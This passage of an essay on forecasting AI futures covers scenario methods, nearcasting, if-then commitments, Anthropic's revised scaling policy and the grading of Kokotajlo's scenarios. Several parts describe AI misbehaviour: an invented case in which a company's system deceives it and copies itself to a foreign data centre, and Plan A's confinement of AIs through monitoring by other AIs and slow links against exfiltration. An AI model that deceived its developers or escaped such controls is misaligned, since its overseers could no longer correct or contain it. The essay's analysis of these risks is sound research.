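Her final answers are consistent, but her estimate of the chance of a break-up has tripled because she split that outcome into more pieces, even though she learned nothing about Canada. Tetlock's foxes also tended not to return to their original estimates after adjusting, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

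The same could happen with a set of AI scenarios. If four out of five end badly, a reader who estimates the probability of each separately and then scales the estimates to total 100% may conclude that a bad outcome is very likely just because the author wrote more scenarios that end badly.

Tetlock's evidence that scenario exercises make probabilities incoherent is better than his evidence that they make forecasts less accurate. Probabilities that add up to 158% are wrong whatever happens, but the loss of accuracy depends partly on the outcome. Canada stayed together, so an exercise that made people take its collapse more seriously was bound to make their forecasts worse. The same exercise might have helped on a question where the surprising outcome occurred, and nobody knows yet whether transformative AI is such a question.

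### Themes and details

Scenarios can still be useful. Tversky and Kahneman say that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but can badly mislead people who use them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

They also point out that a less probable statement may be more valuable. A forecast that inflation will be between 6% and 9% is less likely to be right than a forecast of 3% to 12%, but it may be more useful to someone setting a budget. A detailed scenario takes this trade-off further, since it is even more specific and even less likely to be right.

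Planners usually care about how probable a story's theme is, meaning the part it shares with many other stories. Karnofsky draws the same distinction between theme and detail by contrasting a warming climate with rain on one particular day. He admits that it takes judgment to tell robust themes from details too specific to bet on. As a rule of thumb, he trusts predictions about what technology will be able to do at a given price more than predictions about which products people will use or how they will live.

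Suppose that in one scenario, a leading AI company discovers in March 2028 that its best system has been deceiving it. A memo leaks, the board votes five to four to keep using the system, and the system then copies itself to a data centre abroad. The central theme is that a leading company finds strong evidence that its system is deceptive and keeps using it. An analyst gives the full story a 1% chance and the theme 40%. Both figures are invented, and 1% is high for a story this specific.

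It may help to picture 1,000 possible futures. The theme occurs in 400 of them and the full story in 10.

- If the theme comes true, the story will still be wrong 390 times out of 400. A reader who dismisses the scenario because the memo never leaked would be making a mistake in nearly every future where its warning was right.
- If all we learn is that the full story didn't happen, the theme still occurs in 390 of the remaining 990 futures. Its probability falls from 40% to 39.4%.
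- A precaution that works whenever a company finds such evidence is useful in 400 futures. One that depends on a single board member changing sides is useful in perhaps 10.

Some details do support the theme, however. Suppose the deception mostly arises when companies train AI by rewarding results, and that companies do this in 600 of the 1,000 futures. The theme occurs in 360 of those 600 but in only 40 of the other 400. If companies train their systems in some other way, the theme's probability drops from 40% to 10%. Scenario writers could help readers a lot by stating which details the conclusion depends on and which are only illustrative.

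Themes can also be abused, because an author whose story fails can nearly always find a theme vague enough to have come true. "AI companies face hard choices about safety" would fit almost any future, so its high probability is uninformative. The author has to choose the theme before the events and word it precisely enough that it could turn out false.

### Safer ways to reach a number

The simplest remedy is to count cases. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group. Small changes to the questions greatly changed the share of students who did this.

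| Form of the question | Students who made the error |
|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
| Percentages, after first estimating how many men were over 55 | 31% |
| Numbers of men out of 100 | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100, after first estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

A forecaster can do something similar by dividing up 1,000 imagined futures. This makes the mistake easier to see, because the futures in which an AI company is robbed and then hacked must come out of those in which it is robbed. The forecaster should also set the totals before dividing them. In the Canadian example, the expert would have assigned 150 futures to a break-up, then divided those among the six paths, an average of 25 each. She could still decide that an overlooked path deserved more than her total allowed, but she would have to take the extra futures from elsewhere in the 1,000 and say why.

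The essay *Burdensome Details* recommends that forecasters cut a probability by a factor of at least four when they see the word "and". That would have worked for the forecasters in Istanbul, whose 0.47% would have become about 0.12%, just below the 0.14% for the break in relations alone. But it is too crude as a general rule, because the size of the cut should depend on how likely the second event is given the first. "AI automates most programming and programmers' wages fall" calls for a smaller cut than "AI automates most programming and France leaves the EU".

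Training may help as well. Collins's *Better forecasting* describes a forecasting project that gave people less than an hour of training a year in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. The scenario course covered driving forces and best and worst cases, but also taught that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%. Collins sees limited evidence that people can learn to overcome their biases, and considers the project's training a rare exception. So thinking in scenarios needn't make a forecast worse, at least if people learn to check that their probabilities add up.

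### Two estimates for Magma

Siegmann and Lifland, whose objections to Karnofsky's alignment plan appeared earlier, also estimated the chance that, in his nearcast, Magma would avoid an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Siegmann gave 56%, with a range of 42% to 78%, and Lifland gave 25%, with a range of 10% to 50%.

These figures assume that Karnofsky's scenario is under way, in which Magma is about to develop transformative AI, takes the danger fairly seriously, and has at least six months for extra precautions. Lifland wrote that he might be significantly more pessimistic without those advantages, and that he might be more optimistic with longer timelines. His 25% is therefore a poor guide to his view of the world's overall chances.

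Siegmann's probability of 56% already expresses her uncertainty about what will happen to Magma. Her range shows where she was 90% confident her estimate would end up if she spent a few more months thinking about the question full time. Lifland's range has the same meaning. Both ranges are wide, which suggests that neither of them considered the numbers very stable.

They reached their estimates by different routes. Lifland listed the ways in which Magma might succeed and added up their probabilities:

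- a theoretical insight that nobody has foreseen (10%);
- something like agent foundations, a mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason (5%);
- a makeshift method, such as debate between AI systems, that turns out to work fully (5%);
- using AI to interpret another AI's internal workings, then redirecting its search for plans towards human values (5%).

The sum treats the four as mutually exclusive. If they were independent instead, the chance of at least one would be about 23%, so the assumption hardly matters. It matters more that his list could be incomplete, but the 10% for unforeseen insights covers some of what he might have missed.

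Siegmann began with the possibility that AI would turn out to do what its developers intend without months of special work, which she put at 10% to 60%. If it didn't, she gave Magma a 50% chance of having advanced AI assistants to help. With them, it would avoid catastrophe 50% to 90% of the time, and without them 10% of the time. Taking the middle of each range gives

0.35 + 0.65 × (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.61.

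Her own model, which used the full ranges, gave 56%.

Much of the gap comes from what each thinks success requires. Siegmann assumed, for simplicity, that it is enough for AI to do what its developers intend. Lifland was more than 95% confident that Magma would eventually need something harder, an AI that people could trust with full control of the future. He also doubted that Magma could hold off other people's dangerous AI for more than a few years, or that makeshift methods would work without better theory. They would probably make more progress by debating whether obedient AI is enough than by debating whether 56% or 25% is right.

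They were closer on how much current work on AI risk improves the odds, which matters more to someone choosing a career. Both thought it helps only slightly. If half of the people doing this work disappeared, weighted by talent, Lifland thought Magma's chance of success would fall by about 3% in relative terms, from 25% to roughly 24.3%. Siegmann's figure was 0.4%, from 56% to 55.8%. Both described these as very rough guesses, and Lifland gave a range of 0.5% to 10%.

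### Tying a distant outcome to nearer questions

Lifland and Siegmann broke the outcome into parts, but most of them won't be settled until Magma, or a company like it, exists. The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a method called a conditional tree, which connects the distant outcome to questions that will be answered sooner. Forecasters look for near-term events that would change their minds about the outcome, estimate the probability of each event, and then estimate the outcome's probability if the event happens and if it doesn't.

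The theme from the invented scenario had a 40% chance of coming true. Suppose a forecaster estimates the chance that, within a year, an outside evaluator will catch a leading company's AI deceiving its developers in real work. She puts it at 70% if the theme is going to come true and 20% if it isn't. In 1,000 futures, these probabilities give the following counts.

| | Theme comes true | Theme doesn't come true | Probability of the theme |
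|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator catches deception | 280 | 120 | 70% |
| Evaluator doesn't | 120 | 480 | 20% |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 40% |

The question is informative because either answer will change her estimate a lot, by 24 percentage points on average. She could instead ask whether the company will release a new model this year, which she thinks has a 50% chance if the theme will come true and a 45% chance otherwise. That answer would change her estimate by only about 2.4 points on average. Forecasting sites have many questions like the second one, which are interesting in themselves but are little help in predicting the long run.

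She can add another question below each branch, such as whether the company stops using the system after the evaluator's report. She can also use the tree to check her consistency, since the probabilities on the branches have to average out to the 40% she started with. In the pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, respondents estimated how much AI would speed up its own development given certain evaluation results, which resembles a single level of such a tree.

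Tetlock and the policy scholar Peter Scoblic have proposed a similar way to combine scenarios with forecasting. Each scenario gets a cluster of questions that forecasters can answer fairly soon, and the answers show which scenario the world is moving towards. The scenario helps people think of questions they would otherwise miss, and the forecasts replace the impression of likelihood that a good story creates. Using scenarios and forecasts for these separate purposes makes sense given Tetlock's own results on Canada.

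A cluster of questions is better than one because a single event can happen for reasons that have little to do with the scenario. But the questions have to provide separate evidence. If three independent questions were each as informative as the one about the evaluator, and all were answered "yes", the theme's probability would rise from 40% to about 97%. If all three answers came from the same leaked report, it should rise only to 70%. Questions written for one story are quite likely to overlap in this way.

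Forecasters may also be tempted to choose questions because they are easy to settle. For example, whether a company publishes a safety report by June is a much clearer question than whether its managers would act on a bad report, but the managers' response may affect the outcome more.

### What readers do with the story

Readers of a published scenario are in much the same position as the forecasters who saw only the version that included the invasion of Poland. They get the detailed story, with its causes filled in, and no plain statement of the outcome to compare it with. Tversky and Kahneman think experiments that show each person only one version may be a better guide to everyday reasoning than ones that show both, since people rarely see both together in real life.

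Some readers do take scenarios as predictions. Some newspapers, for example, treated the year in *AI 2027* as a firm forecast. But their coverage doesn't show how much the scenario changed anyone's estimate of the probability of an AI takeover. The experiments suggest that a vivid account would raise that estimate, but they used short descriptions and participants had little at stake. A reader with strong views about AI might respond to a long story by looking for its weakest step.

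An author can give the probabilities of both the story and its ending in one line, such as "I give this sequence of events less than 1%, and some kind of takeover by 2035 about 20%." This would make it much harder to quote the scenario as a prophecy.

A more serious worry is that a story could help bring about what it describes. Suppose the American and Chinese governments would each race to build transformative AI if they thought the other was more than 60% likely to do so. Both put the chance at 50%, so neither races. Then officials on both sides read a gripping story about a race and, through an ordinary bias, judge the other side more likely to race because they can now imagine it more easily. Their estimates rise to 65%, so both governments start racing and the story comes true.

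Publishing a scenario can also make its events less likely. Officials who read a scenario in which an AI model is stolen may pay for better security and prevent the theft. The scenario then looks like a bad prediction even though it was useful as a warning.

Authors who give a probability should therefore say whether it accounts for how people will react to the story. An estimate that ignores these reactions, like Cotra's baseline in which nobody responds to the warning signs, can help people decide how to respond. An estimate that includes them is better for someone who has to live with the outcome, but its author must guess who will read the story, what they will believe, and whether they will cooperate or arm themselves.

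## Testing a plan against scenarios

Karnofsky took up nearcasting because he had grants to make and couldn't tell which would help. By that standard, a nearcast is useful only if somebody acts differently now because of it. He ended his deployment analysis with a list of things people should already be doing, many of which would produce things that Magma or IAIA would badly need in a crisis but could hardly produce during one.

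- IAIA would need ways to track AI projects around the world and judge how dangerous a system is, and staff whom both companies and governments trust. People can work on the methods and gain the experience before any such agency exists.
- AI companies should build very strong security, and legal arrangements for sharing findings with trusted competitors without publishing them. They should also be able to keep exciting new capabilities quiet, since the excitement may draw careless companies into the field.
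- A company that comes to believe transformative AI is around the corner should already know which competitors are cautious, whom to approach in government, and how they are likely to react.
- Companies can favour AI that finds security holes or points out other systems' misbehaviour. They can also demonstrate misbehaviour early, while it is still harmless.

In *What AI companies can do today to help*, Karnofsky adds that a company should discuss in advance when it would stop training more powerful models, whom it would tell if it thought it was building something dangerous, and what it would do with AI that could do most of what people can. He also wants companies to choose investors and employees who would accept an expensive decision, and a legal structure that would allow one, because shareholders could sue an ordinary corporation for refusing to deploy a profitable but dangerous system.

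Most of this would be useful in many futures, so a reader can accept it while doubting the nearcast. Karnofsky's advice about what to leave for later is more likely to go out of date. In 2022, he thought it was too early to push for an actual regulator or for heavy regulation of AI, and anyone using the list now has to reconsider that judgment.

### Ranking research projects

*The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it* (Buck, 2023) uses a nearcast to choose among research projects. Buck imagines that Magma, a hypothetical AI company, has to align a transformative system with the methods available now and does so as sensibly as it can. He describes the plan Magma would probably follow, then asks how much each project would improve it. By this standard, a technique that Magma would have used anyway adds little.

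He sorted projects by the reason for expecting an improvement.

| Reason to expect the project to help | Kind of project |
|---|---|
| Magma could use the result at once | Techniques that researchers have already shown to work |
| The result wouldn't depend on what AI turns out to be like | Theoretical work on the worst case |
| Researchers could test techniques on something close to the real problem | Experiments that deliberately produce misaligned behaviour |
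| The work is cheap and seems relevant | Easy projects without a strong rationale |
| Success would be extremely valuable | Tools for reading a model's internal states |

The ranking changes over time. Buck expected that once researchers had good demonstrations of misalignment, the cheap projects would look much better, because people could see which tricks worked. By then, there would probably be too little time left for theoretical work and long shots.

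Buck was least comfortable assuming that Magma would be competent. If companies are going to be reckless, he might do more good by getting them to behave reasonably than by improving techniques they will ignore. He also admitted that the method hadn't clearly paid off. He guessed it had made his previous year's research perhaps twice as good.

When Buck published the talk in June 2023, he regretted a more serious mistake. He now thought companies following the plan within ten years would run a 10–20% risk of an AI takeover, and that his attitude to this had been "way too blasé". A nearcaster can easily make this mistake by taking a dire situation as given and looking for the best plan within it, which may still be a terrible plan to aim for. Buck suggested aiming for enough coordination to reduce the risk to about 1%, partly by automating research over a decade instead of a year.

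### Writing the story in which the plan works

In October 2025, AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposed a test for any plan to make advanced AI go well. Whoever proposes the plan should try to write a plausible story, even just a page long, in which it makes the world better. Unlike scenario planning, which explores a range of futures, scenario scrutiny is used to find where a particular plan fails.

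At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given its constraints and what the others are doing. If a treaty leaves a country with an obvious reason to break it, the writer has to explain why the country doesn't cheat.

Some proposals run into trouble early because they leave out important details. Someone who calls for "democratic, multinational development of AGI" may discover that they don't know what it would involve. Someone who recommends retraining office workers has to name the jobs they will move to and say how long AI will take to learn those too. A writer whose plan is to beat China to AGI still has to decide whether the United States should use a one-year lead to sabotage Chinese projects, sell China the technology or simply enjoy the growth until China catches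 up.

AI Futures Project also considers a law that makes AI companies strictly liable for harm. In a situation taken from *AI 2027*, OpenBrain doesn't know whether its best system is aligned, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control if it continues and will lose its lead if it stops. The threat of a lawsuit seems unlikely to settle which it should do. A supporter of the law can reply that it is meant for a world where misuse is the main danger, or that it is only one part of a larger package. The group accepts both replies. For partial measures, it suggests finding a scenario in which the measure matters, then asking how likely that scenario is and how much the writer had to distort the expected course of events to reach it.

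The group's best example comes from drafting its own scenario, in which the United States and China agree to pause before either has a superhuman coder. The writers realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which didn't exist. They added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, and also changed their current policy priorities. They noticed the gap only when they tried to put the events in order, though an arms control expert might have spotted it without writing any fiction.

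A plan that passes the test may still be a bad one. The group compares the story to the blueprint in a construction firm's bid. A client should require one, but it isn't enough to win the firm the contract. Simply being specific can also make writers more confident, even if they glossed over the parts that confused them.

One reader objected that the equilibrium test fails for leaders such as Donald Trump, whose tariffs and export controls the reader attributed to ego or whim. If leaders often act against their interests, a plan may be right to depend on that. AI Futures Project replied that such dependence counts against a plan but does not necessarily rule it out. A planner could reasonably argue that a president will probably behave irrationally in the way the plan requires.

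That reply seems right, but it turns a pass-or-fail test into a question of probability. A plan that needs one fairly likely surprise may be worth trying if the benefit is large, but one that needs several is much less promising. Even plans that pass the test are at risk from erratic leaders, who may wreck an agreement that serves everyone's interests.

### Plan A

The group published Plan A in July 2026. *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, calls it a "wish list" rather than another prediction. Plan A starts from a situation like the one in *AI 2027* and describes each year until 2040, with more than a dozen supplements on the details. The writers assume that the United States makes only good choices from the start, while everyone else follows their own interests, even when that means trying to thwart the Americans.

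1. In the late 2020s, the United States proposes joint regulation of AI, and China agrees. China has similar fears about losing control, and because it is behind, an enforced tie suits it.
2. The two countries jointly control the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. The group estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare.
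3. From the early 2030s, both countries raise a shared limit on AI capability at the same pace. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the most brilliant people.
4. Vast numbers of these systems work on alignment, medicine and much else. Because nobody can be sure the systems are aligned, safety depends mainly on confining them. AIs from other companies and countries watch them, and the data centres' connections are so slow that smuggling a model out over the network would take decades.
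5. Around 2040, if people have become very certain that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over a few things such as launching nuclear weapons. People continue to decide ordinary policy. Only then does anyone build superintelligence.

The plan has a deadline because the agreement may not last. Alexander notes that the last major nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026. China might also have hidden the missing 1.5% of chips, and the group calculates that a secret project using them would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let almost anyone train dangerous AI, and inspecting large data centres would then no longer be enough.

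Alexander says Plan A is meant to be a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician proposes banning data centres or retraining workers, he wants people to ask where the proposal leads and whether the result is as good as Plan A. He welcomed the plan warmly, but he also wrote parts of it, so his praise is weak evidence of how outsiders judge it. The group expected many readers to balk at the idea of an agreement that works even if both sides try to cheat.

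A writer can make almost any plan succeed by assuming that everyone cooperates. Plan A assumes cooperation only from the United States. That assumption is justified because the plan is advice to the American government and has to describe what happens if the government follows it.

But in the United States, presidents, Congress, companies and voters would all have to support the plan for more than a decade. If the plan had an 80% chance of surviving each of the three presidential terms between January 2029 and January 2041, given that it had survived the earlier ones, it would have about a 50% chance of surviving all three. The writers hope that trustworthy AI forecasters will persuade voters and politicians to make good decisions, which assumes that people will believe the forecasters. The group can now write the long pause that is missing from *AI 2027* partly because the group assumes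 a wise American president.

Plan A is therefore better evidence of what good American policy could achieve than of how likely such policy is. A version in which a new president withdraws from the agreement in 2033 would test the plan further. It would show which steps are still useful after a breakdown and which leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried them.

### Choosing with and without probabilities

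Someone who wants to compare plans has to score each one in several scenarios. Suppose a government can afford only one of three programmes: retraining workers, protecting AI models from theft, or developing technology for verifying a treaty. Its advisers score the benefit of each programme in each scenario from 0 to 10. The figures are invented.

| | AI stalls | Gradual progress | Fast progress, rivals negotiate | Fast progress, rivals race |
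|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Retraining | 3 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Security | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Verification | 0 | 3 | 10 | 1 |

The expected value of a programme is the average of its scores, weighted by the probabilities. For retraining, this is

0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.8.

Security gets 4.2 and verification 2.7, so a government that goes by expected value chooses retraining.

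The government could instead try to minimise its largest possible regret. A programme's regret in a scenario is the gap between its score and the best score available in that scenario. If rivals are willing to negotiate, a government that chose retraining scores 2 when it could have scored 10, so its regret is 8.

| Regret | AI stalls | Gradual progress | Fast progress, rivals negotiate | Fast progress, rivals race | Largest |
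|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Security | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Verification | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

This rule selects security because it has the smallest maximum regret, although retraining has a higher expected value. The calculation doesn't use probabilities, which makes it convenient for scenario sets without them, such as the British one.

Because this method uses no probabilities, a very unlikely scenario counts as much as a likely one. Suppose an adviser adds a fifth scenario in which retraining scores 12 and the other programmes score 0. The largest regret for security and for verification rises to 12, while for retraining it stays at 8. The government would now choose retraining, even if the new scenario had one chance in a million. Whoever chooses the scenarios can therefore decide the result without saying how likely any of them is.

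Comparing expected values may also require less precise probabilities than people fear. In the example, the two fast scenarios have a combined probability of 30%. If the relative probabilities within each pair of scenarios stay the same, security has a higher expected value than retraining once that figure passes about 37%. The advisers only have to agree on whether the combined probability is above or below that threshold. If both rules had selected the same programme, the advisers might not have needed to discuss the probabilities at all.

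### If-then commitments

Companies can also avoid arguing about dates by tying their precautions to what AI can do. Karnofsky's primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes promises of the form "if an AI model has capability X", then precautions Y must be in place. A fuller version adds that the developer will delay the AI if necessary (Karnofsky, 2024). For instance, a company might promise that if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, it will not release the model without strong protection against theft and misuse.

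Someone who expects that capability in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2040 can support the same promise. The company must take the precautions sooner if progress is fast, and doesn't take on their burden too early if it is slow.

Even with this promise, the company needs forecasts, because precautions take time. Suppose it takes 18 months to protect a model against a hostile government's hackers, and the company can tell only six months ahead that a dangerous capability is coming. It must either rely on a forecast and start work a year before that warning, or be ready to wait a year before it can safely use the model.

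Companies may also fail to act when the condition comes true. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, imagines a promise someone might have written in 2020 to pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, or pretended to be aligned. The post argues that AI models have now done, or nearly done, all of these things, and that companies should pause because nobody knows which precautions are appropriate. Conditions are easy to choose after seeing the results, and "what looks like" deception could cover trivial cases. Still, a company approaching a threshold could usefully ask whether it would have agreed a few years earlier to carry on at this point.

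In his advice to AI companies, Karnofsky said commitments should generally be non-binding because nobody can predict the future in enough detail. He hoped that making a commitment would still make a company more likely to do the right thing when another choice was more profitable.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was a prominent if-then commitment. It defined levels of AI capability and the precautions each would require. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate precautions in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as requiring Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of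 more powerful models".

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026), which dropped the pledge. Shapero (2026) reports in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* that the company had hoped the industry would come to agree about the risks, but it hadn't. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong precautions, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could end up less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company replaced a binary trigger with more flexible responses. The policy now contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports with provisions for external review, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

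Anthropic's argument is a version of what Karnofsky calls inaction risk. Scenario scrutiny would have exposed the problem with the original pledge. In the most obvious scenario, Anthropic reaches a threshold without adequate precautions and pauses, while a competitor two months behind keeps going. For the pause to make the world much safer, the scenario's writer has to explain why the competitor also stops or why a government steps in.

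*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post written in a personal capacity, says that Anthropic could always revise the policy. In earlier versions, the company had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. The post concedes that people could easily get the impression of a firmer promise.

The trouble with Anthropic's argument is that every company can use it. If three companies each refuse to stop while the others continue, none of them stops, even if all three would prefer a joint pause. Anthropic also has a large commercial interest in continuing, so outsiders can't easily tell how much safety influenced the decision. The argument may still be correct, but a company that wanted to drop a promise for financial reasons would probably make much the same argument.

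The revision is good evidence that a voluntary if-then commitment can't bind a company that decides to change it. Such commitments may still be useful, though. GovAI says that safety frameworks like Anthropic's have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. A law can also bind a company's competitors, which would remove the main reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge. Semafor reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation.

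Companies could also promise to pause if the other leading developers do. Such a promise would barely constrain a company until the others matched it, and no company would have to stop alone. But each company would need a way to check that the others had stopped, and companies and governments would have to develop much of the technology for that before the pause began.

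## Checking a scenario against events and rewriting it

Once some of a scenario's dates have passed, readers can compare it with what happened. Karnofsky hoped that people who repeated a nearcast over the years would learn from how their conclusions changed. Kokotajlo's two scenarios are good test cases because both make many dated claims and several people have checked them.

### How to grade a story

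Grading is simple if the forecaster gave probabilities. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

*hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forum post, scores ten predictions. Its author had given an 80% chance that by the end of the year no AI would play Pokémon or a similarly hard video game as well as a typical ten-year-old. The AI had to do it without special training and with only generic software around it. By June, AI models had finished two Pokémon games, so the prediction seems to have failed, giving a squared error of 0.64 on that question. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would still miss one in five predictions made at 80%, so a single miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting. The rules were unusually specific, but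 the author still had to judge whether the 50 hours one model took was close to a child's time.

Scenarios rarely come with probabilities, so a grader first has to turn them into a list of claims. Some claims are measurable, such as a company's revenue in a given month. Others are qualitative, such as "the hype is building", and careful graders may disagree about them, so a single score for both kinds looks more exact than it is.

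Counting hits also treats a late event like one that never happened. Suppose a story describes ten events in 2026, and all ten happen in the right order, each four months late. A grader who requires the right month gives the story zero, though anyone who had used it to prepare would have been ready. It makes more sense to measure pace, which is the story time the world has covered divided by the real time it took. If the world needs nine months to get through six months of the story, the pace is about 67%. This works only if events are roughly following the story's direction, so the grader has to check that first.

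Graders should also decide in advance which claims count, how to weigh them, and what to do if a data source disappears. Otherwise they will make these choices when they already know which options make the scenario look more accurate.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published a story that described each year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (Spicer, 2025) extracted 35 claims about the first three years and scored each from 0 to 2 for correctness and from 1 to 5 for how hard it had been to foresee.

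| Year described | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The published totals in the last two columns are 8 and 6, but the yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.)

The share of claims that were fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect when each year of a story depends on the last. All the wrong claims were at least speculative when Kokotajlo made them. Spicer thought the technical claims did better than those about society, which fits Karnofsky's rule of thumb that it is safer to predict what technology can do than how people will use it.

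The grading was rough. Spicer spent about an hour on it, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Lifland. He also had an AI model grade the claims for 2022 and 2023. The model had no access to the web, and its correctness scores differed from his by 0.75 points on average, which is a lot on a two-point scale.

Kokotajlo reviewed the story himself in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The table gives some of the main predictions they discussed.

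| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 2023, AI earns enough to recoup training costs within a year or so | Right |
| The United States and China fight over chips in 2024 | Right, but the restrictions came in 2022 |
| In 2025, developers care less about bigger models and more about "bureaucracies" of AIs that work for longer before answering | Close to today's AI agents |
| AI learns to act as an agent by playing games such as Diplomacy | Companies used maths, coding and web research problems instead |
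| The chip shortage eases in 2024 as new factories open | It got worse |
| AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into separate political camps by 2026 | Mostly wrong |
| Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots in 2026 | Too low; Kokotajlo puts the figure in the billions |

The two reviews disagree about one of Kokotajlo's prominent predictions, that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024. Spicer listed it among the most impressive predictions, while Collier listed it among the things that didn't happen, and Kokotajlo agreed with her. The word "substantially" allows either reading. The propaganda prediction is also hard to grade, because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. Kokotajlo counts it as a miss but thinks the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to as large as he feared.

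Even with these doubts, the record is impressive. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that a reader who missed the publication date could take the story for a garbled but reasonable history. It is less clear how much we can infer from this record about Kokotajlo's later forecasts, because people remember and reread the scenarios that succeed. Suppose 100 people had written such stories in 2021. Ten were skilled and each had a 40% chance of doing this well, while the other 90 each had a 5% chance. About four skilled writers and four or five lucky ones would have a record like Kokotajlo's, and a reader who heard only about these eight or nine couldn't tell the skilled from the lucky.

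Kokotajlo told Collier that he got lucky with the exact years, and that his record should change people's opinion of him by an amount that is "not zero, but not infinite". He also said that the earlier story covered a few changes, from AI that predicts text to AI that acts as an agent, while *AI 2027* describes many more. But *AI 2027* is the fairer test in one way, because it was famous before anyone could check it, so nobody selected it for being right.

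### The first grading of AI 2027

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. It estimated a pace for each measurable claim and concluded in February that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's speed.

The figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 measurable predictions were about computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. Averaging within each category first and then across categories gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

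Suppose, for example, that seven predictions about computing power are on pace, while four other categories have two predictions each, all of which are progressing at half the predicted pace. The average is 73% of the predicted pace if each of the 15 predictions counts equally, but 60% if each of the five categories does.

The authors preferred categories because they think computing power says less about the pace of AI than abilities do. That is a sensible reason, and it led them to the less flattering number, but they hadn't fixed the rule when they published the scenario. The choice matters because they use the pace to forecast. The story begins in April 2025 (2025.25), and full automation of coding arrives around the start of 2027, which is 1.75 years later. At a steady pace p, it would arrive at

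2025.25 + 1.75 / p.

| Pace | Source of the figure | Automated coding arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest average over categories | April 2028 |
| 65% | Headline figure | December 2027 |
| 75% | Mean of individual predictions | August 2027 |
| 84% | Median of individual predictions | May 2027 |

The same 15 results can therefore support dates eleven months apart. (The authors expected slower growth in computing power and staff, which would push the dates back.)

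AI 2027's numerical predictions varied in accuracy. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's time horizon for AI coding grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the scenario's 2025 forecasting model, but at only 66% of the pace of the published curve, which contained an error. Progress on this measure was therefore slightly faster or much slower than predicted, depending on which baseline a grader chooses.

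They judged most of the qualitative claims to be on schedule. AI agents appeared, people found them unreliable, and few used them as personal assistants. They estimated that the top American companies were 0 to 2 months apart, a tighter race than in the story, where OpenBrain's competitors are 3 to 9 months behind.

One reader objected that no company was clearly ahead any more, since each led in different areas, and asked how the authors could grade a lead without naming the leader. The same reader would have given about a B to the claim that companies would update their models "frequently", because the authors never defined the word. Another pointed out that almost all the data on how much AI speeds up AI research came from people's own impressions, though the forecast of an intelligence explosion depends heavily on it. The authors replied that they also wanted better estimates. They had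 overestimated the speed-up in early 2025, so their prediction started from too high a base and arguably got too harsh a grade.

These complaints about particular items are reasonable, but a bigger limitation is that the scenario's first two years mostly continue existing trends, while the alarming events come in 2027. An author could be right about revenue and test scores in 2025 and still be wrong about AI deceiving its developers two years later.

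### Later readings

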